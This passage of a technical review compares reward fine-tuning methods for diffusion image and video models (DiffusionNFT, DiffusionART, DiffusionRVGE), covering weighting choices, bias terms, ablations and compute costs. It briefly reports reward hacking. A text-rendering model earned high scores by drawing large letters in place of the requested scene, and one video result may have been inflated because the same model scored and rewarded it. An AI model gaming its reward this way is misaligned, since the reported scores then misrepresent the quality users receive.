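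The rule excludes some bad choices but leaves many open. For the reward term, Xu and colleagues consider every weight of the form t^α with α of zero or more, and all of these are bounded. The rule therefore can't decide between GRPO-Guard's nearly uniform weights and PCPO's proportional ones. They chose between the remaining options by experiment:

- The step-noise estimate was not very sensitive to α.
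- Both finished-image estimates were more stable with a larger α, which favours noisy states. The single-image version also needed a falling learning rate.
- A penalty on moving away from v_old worked best for the finished-image estimates when it was strongest at nearly clean states. (One sentence in the paper swaps this weight with the one for the reward.)
- Multiplying that penalty by the advantage made training unstable with all three estimates.

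In an ablation, Xu and colleagues removed the stabilizing moving average and penalty from DiffusionNFT, and training on PickScore failed after 60 GPU-hours. Switching to the group-averaged estimate made training more stable but lowered performance. With both new weights added, the model reached a PickScore of 23.52 in 60 GPU-hours, while the original DiffusionNFT reached 23.38 in 160.

In three runs of each method, the average PickScore after 72 GPU-hours was 23.56 for the new method and 23.22 for DiffusionNFT, and repeated runs differed by only about 0.01. The new method is faster partly because it needs one fewer network evaluation per training state, which cut the time per epoch from 115 to 97 seconds. On text rendering, it was about twice as fast as AWM and three times as fast as DiffusionNFT.

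### Where the two explanations agree

Both groups found that training on finished images is faster once the weights no longer emphasise nearly clean states. Both also got good results with little or no noise in the sampler. Xu and colleagues suggest lower variance as another likely reason for the speed, which is consistent with the theorem behind AWM.

Neither study shows how much of the speed comes from variance. The three-way PickScore experiment has no run that combines the step-noise estimate with bounded weights. Xu and colleagues tested that combination separately, at a different noise level. Choi and colleagues changed the estimate and, in their fastest runs, also the sampler. Their finished-image runs trained on re-noised images and their trajectory runs on states the sampler visited, so the inputs differed as well as the estimates.

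The lower variance also doesn't come from assigning credit more precisely, since both estimates multiply a direction by the advantage of the whole image.

### A pull that has nothing to do with reward

Variance does not easily explain the failed run, because the lower-variance estimate did worse. *DiffusionART* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bias in forward-noising methods that could have caused the failure.

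The usual derivation assumes that the network's velocity at x_t equals the average flow-matching target over the network's own re-noised images. For a real network the two differ by some error e. Wan and colleagues work out what this does to DiffusionNFT. Let r be the reward on DiffusionNFT's scale from 0 to 1 and q its average over the images that could have produced x_t. If v_old is the current network, the update pushes the velocity in the direction

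2 Cov(r, target) + (2q − 1) e

The covariance is the useful part because it points towards the targets of better images. The second part pulls the network towards the average of its own images when q is above one half and pushes it away when q is below. It would do this even if the reward carried no information about how to improve at that state.

For example, suppose the useful part is 0.02 and e is 0.04. At a state that leads to images with an average r of 0.8, the second part adds 0.024 and more than doubles the push. At a state with an average of 0.2, it subtracts 0.024 and reverses the push.

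At t = 1, a state contains no information about the image, so q is about one half and the second part vanishes. The second part grows as the noise falls and the image's quality becomes predictable. This explains why DiffusionNFT collapses when it trains only on good images or only on bad ones. Each half of the loss contains its own share of e, and the two shares cancel only partly.

The same term appears in the finished-image estimate of Xu and colleagues, with V_t in place of 2q − 1. The theoretical weight magnifies it at nearly clean states, where V_t is furthest from zero. The step-noise estimate has no such term, because fresh noise averages to zero regardless of the network's errors. This would explain why training worked with the step-noise estimate, even though it is noisier, and failed with the finished-image estimate, but nobody has tested this directly.

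Xu and colleagues found that squared bias made up less than 2% of their estimates' total error, but this doesn't rule out bias as the explanation. Averaging over images reduces variance but not bias. At 2%, squared bias would equal the variance after averaging about 50 independent images, and training batches contain many more. The study also estimated the reference value gradient from the same 128 trajectories, so a bias shared with the reference would not show up.

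### What the moving average does

Wan and colleagues tested whether DiffusionNFT's trailing average prevents collapse because it makes the training images change more slowly or because v_old also appears in the loss, where it restrains changes to the network. When they kept generating images with the trailing average but removed v_old from the loss, training still collapsed. When they removed the trailing average and instead made two updates on each batch, the second update moved the network back towards where it started. This prevented collapse during the run but made training 15.2 times slower.

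Choi and colleagues used the same kind of moving average as DiffusionNFT in their finished-image runs, so their results show that finished images work well with this protection. One of these runs also needed gradient clipping.

For each prompt, DiffusionART calculates the covariance between the rewards and the finished images and scales it to a standard size to get G. Instead of using re-noised targets, it gives every state along the sampled trajectories a velocity target that shifts the clean-image estimate by a multiple of G. It makes two updates per batch, and the second includes the pull back towards v_old.

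This assigns credit crudely, because all the images for a prompt share one direction, G, at every step. If the better images have a giraffe on the left, the method pushes towards a giraffe on the left even in a nearly finished picture with a giraffe on the right. G is the correct direction only at t = 1, where the state contains no information about the image yet. The loss is weighted by t, so training concentrates on the noisy steps, where the approximation is best. Because G is scaled to a standard size, a group with nearly equal scores gets as large a push as a group with clear differences. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO has a similar effect.

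Even so, DiffusionART learned about as fast as DiffusionNFT on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It took 50 to 100 training steps to match the reward that Flow-GRPO had reached after 500. A method that ignores the differences between denoising steps can compete with the best methods that account for them, at least on these rewards.

On FLUX, DiffusionART scored 0.968 on GenEval after 500 steps, compared with 0.849 for DiffusionNFT and 0.837 for a faster version of Flow-GRPO. DiffusionNFT's training reward fluctuated a lot, but Wan and colleagues had kept its settings from the smaller model. The comparison fairly tests how well each method works without new tuning, but it doesn't show how well DiffusionNFT could do on FLUX if tuned for it.

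### Fitting reward differences to image differences

Wang and Pang (2026), in *DiffusionRVGE*, replace the covariance with a regression. They take a set of finished images and look for the direction u that best predicts the difference in reward from the difference between images:

r_j − r̄ ≈ u · (x_0^j − x̄_0)

A ridge penalty keeps u small, since a few dozen images can't determine its 65,536 entries. Training then changes the network's velocity to shift images along u. The method needs only the reward values, so it works with rewards for object counts and spelling.

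The regression differs from the covariance when images vary more in some respects than in others. Suppose brightness has a variance of 9 and lettering has a variance of 1, and one unit of either raises the reward by 1. The covariance with the reward is then 9 for brightness and 1 for lettering, while the regression gives 1 for both. An update that follows the covariance therefore mostly changes the brightness.

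PickScore is differentiable, so Wang and Pang could compute the real gradient by backpropagating through the whole deterministic sampler and compare their estimates with it. This is a more direct check than the variance measurement. After 200 updates, fitting the rewards to differences between noisy states gave a direction whose average cosine with the real gradient was 0.009, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Fitting them to finished images gave 0.107, which is clearly better but still about 84 degrees from the real gradient, so training relies on averaging a very large number of poor estimates.

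Following the real gradient more closely may not be the best aim. In theory, a direction for the finished image should be passed back through the remaining sampling steps before it is applied to an earlier state. Wang and Pang tried this while keeping the size of each update the same. After 69 updates, PickScore was 23.18, compared with 23.48 when they applied the finished-image direction directly to every state. Passing the direction back also took 2.1 times as much compute per update.

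They found that the best way to generate images depends on the reward. For PickScore, small variations around one trajectory worked better than images from independent starting noise (23.78 against 23.18 after 112 GPU-hours). For GenEval, independent images worked better, reaching 0.92 in 28 GPU-hours. Small variations rarely change, for example, the number of giraffes in an image, so nearly all the images in a set get the same score, and training with very little noise collapsed to about 0.30. A result from one kind of reward, such as the PickScore comparison of Xu and colleagues, may therefore not hold for the other.

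The choice of images to update on also affected the results. With GenEval, Wang and Pang fitted the direction using all 24 images in a group but applied it only to the trajectories of the six with the lowest rewards. This scored 0.92 after 28 GPU-hours, compared with 0.86 when they updated on all 24 and 0.75 when they used the six with the highest rewards.

On identical hardware, DiffusionRVGE reached the same scores as DiffusionNFT 2.1 to 2.6 times faster on PickScore, 2.6 to 4.5 times faster on GenEval and over six times faster on text. The last figure shows why speed on one reward can mislead. The text-trained model reached an accuracy of 0.98, but it often replaced the requested scene with large letters on a flat background. Its GenEval score was 0.15, below the untuned model's 0.24 without guidance. DiffusionNFT's text model, with an accuracy of 0.96, scored 0.25. (The DiffusionRVGE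 run had continued well past the point where it overtook DiffusionNFT, so some of the damage may have come later.)

Adding three preference and prompt-matching scores to the reward largely fixed this. Text accuracy was 0.97 and GenEval 0.51, after 41 GPU-hours instead of 19.5. Wang and Pang also trained one model on five rewards together. It matched or beat DiffusionNFT's joint model on seven of eight measures, using 404 GPU-hours. They claim this is a fifth of DiffusionNFT's compute, but they estimated that compute themselves, at 2,000 GPU-hours or more, because Zheng and colleagues didn't report a figure.

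### Larger models and human judges

Nearly all the experiments that isolate individual causes use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Choi and colleagues also tuned FLUX and raised its GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.93. They tested only their preferred combination, so the result shows that their method also works on FLUX but doesn't explain why. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image, a larger model from Alibaba, on HPSv3 and reached the same reward about four times as fast as DiffusionNFT, but this experiment also compares complete methods, so it doesn't show which difference between them caused the speedup.

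Wan and colleagues moved furthest from the usual setting by using video models of 13 and 14 billion parameters. On HunyuanVideo, DiffusionART took 63 GPU-hours to reach a given visual quality score, and DiffusionNFT took 1,401. The same learned model supplied both the score and the training reward, so one can't tell from it whether some of the gain was reward hacking. With pairwise comparisons as the reward, training on two videos per prompt gave about the same final quality as training on eight and used less than a third of the compute.

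There is little evidence from human judges. Xu and colleagues asked eight people, who didn't know which method had made each image, to judge images from 30 prompts after training on PickScore. Their method got 51.4% of the preferences, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%. This supports the view that their method's higher PickScore reflects better images, but the test was small and they reported no margin of error. People also preferred GRPO-Guard, which learns from recorded steps, to DiffusionNFT, which learns from finished images. If a larger test gave the same order, it would show that people don't always prefer images from the faster family, which includes DiffusionNFT.

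Companies use reward fine-tuning on models they release. Wan and colleagues cite the technical reports for Qwen-Image-2.0-RL and ByteDance's Seedance 1.0 as signs that it has become central to image and video generation. Yixian Xu and Kaiyuan Gao worked on both the Qwen report and the path-space paper, so at least some people who study these methods also tune released models. The published comparisons, however, test research methods on open models that the researchers tuned themselves.
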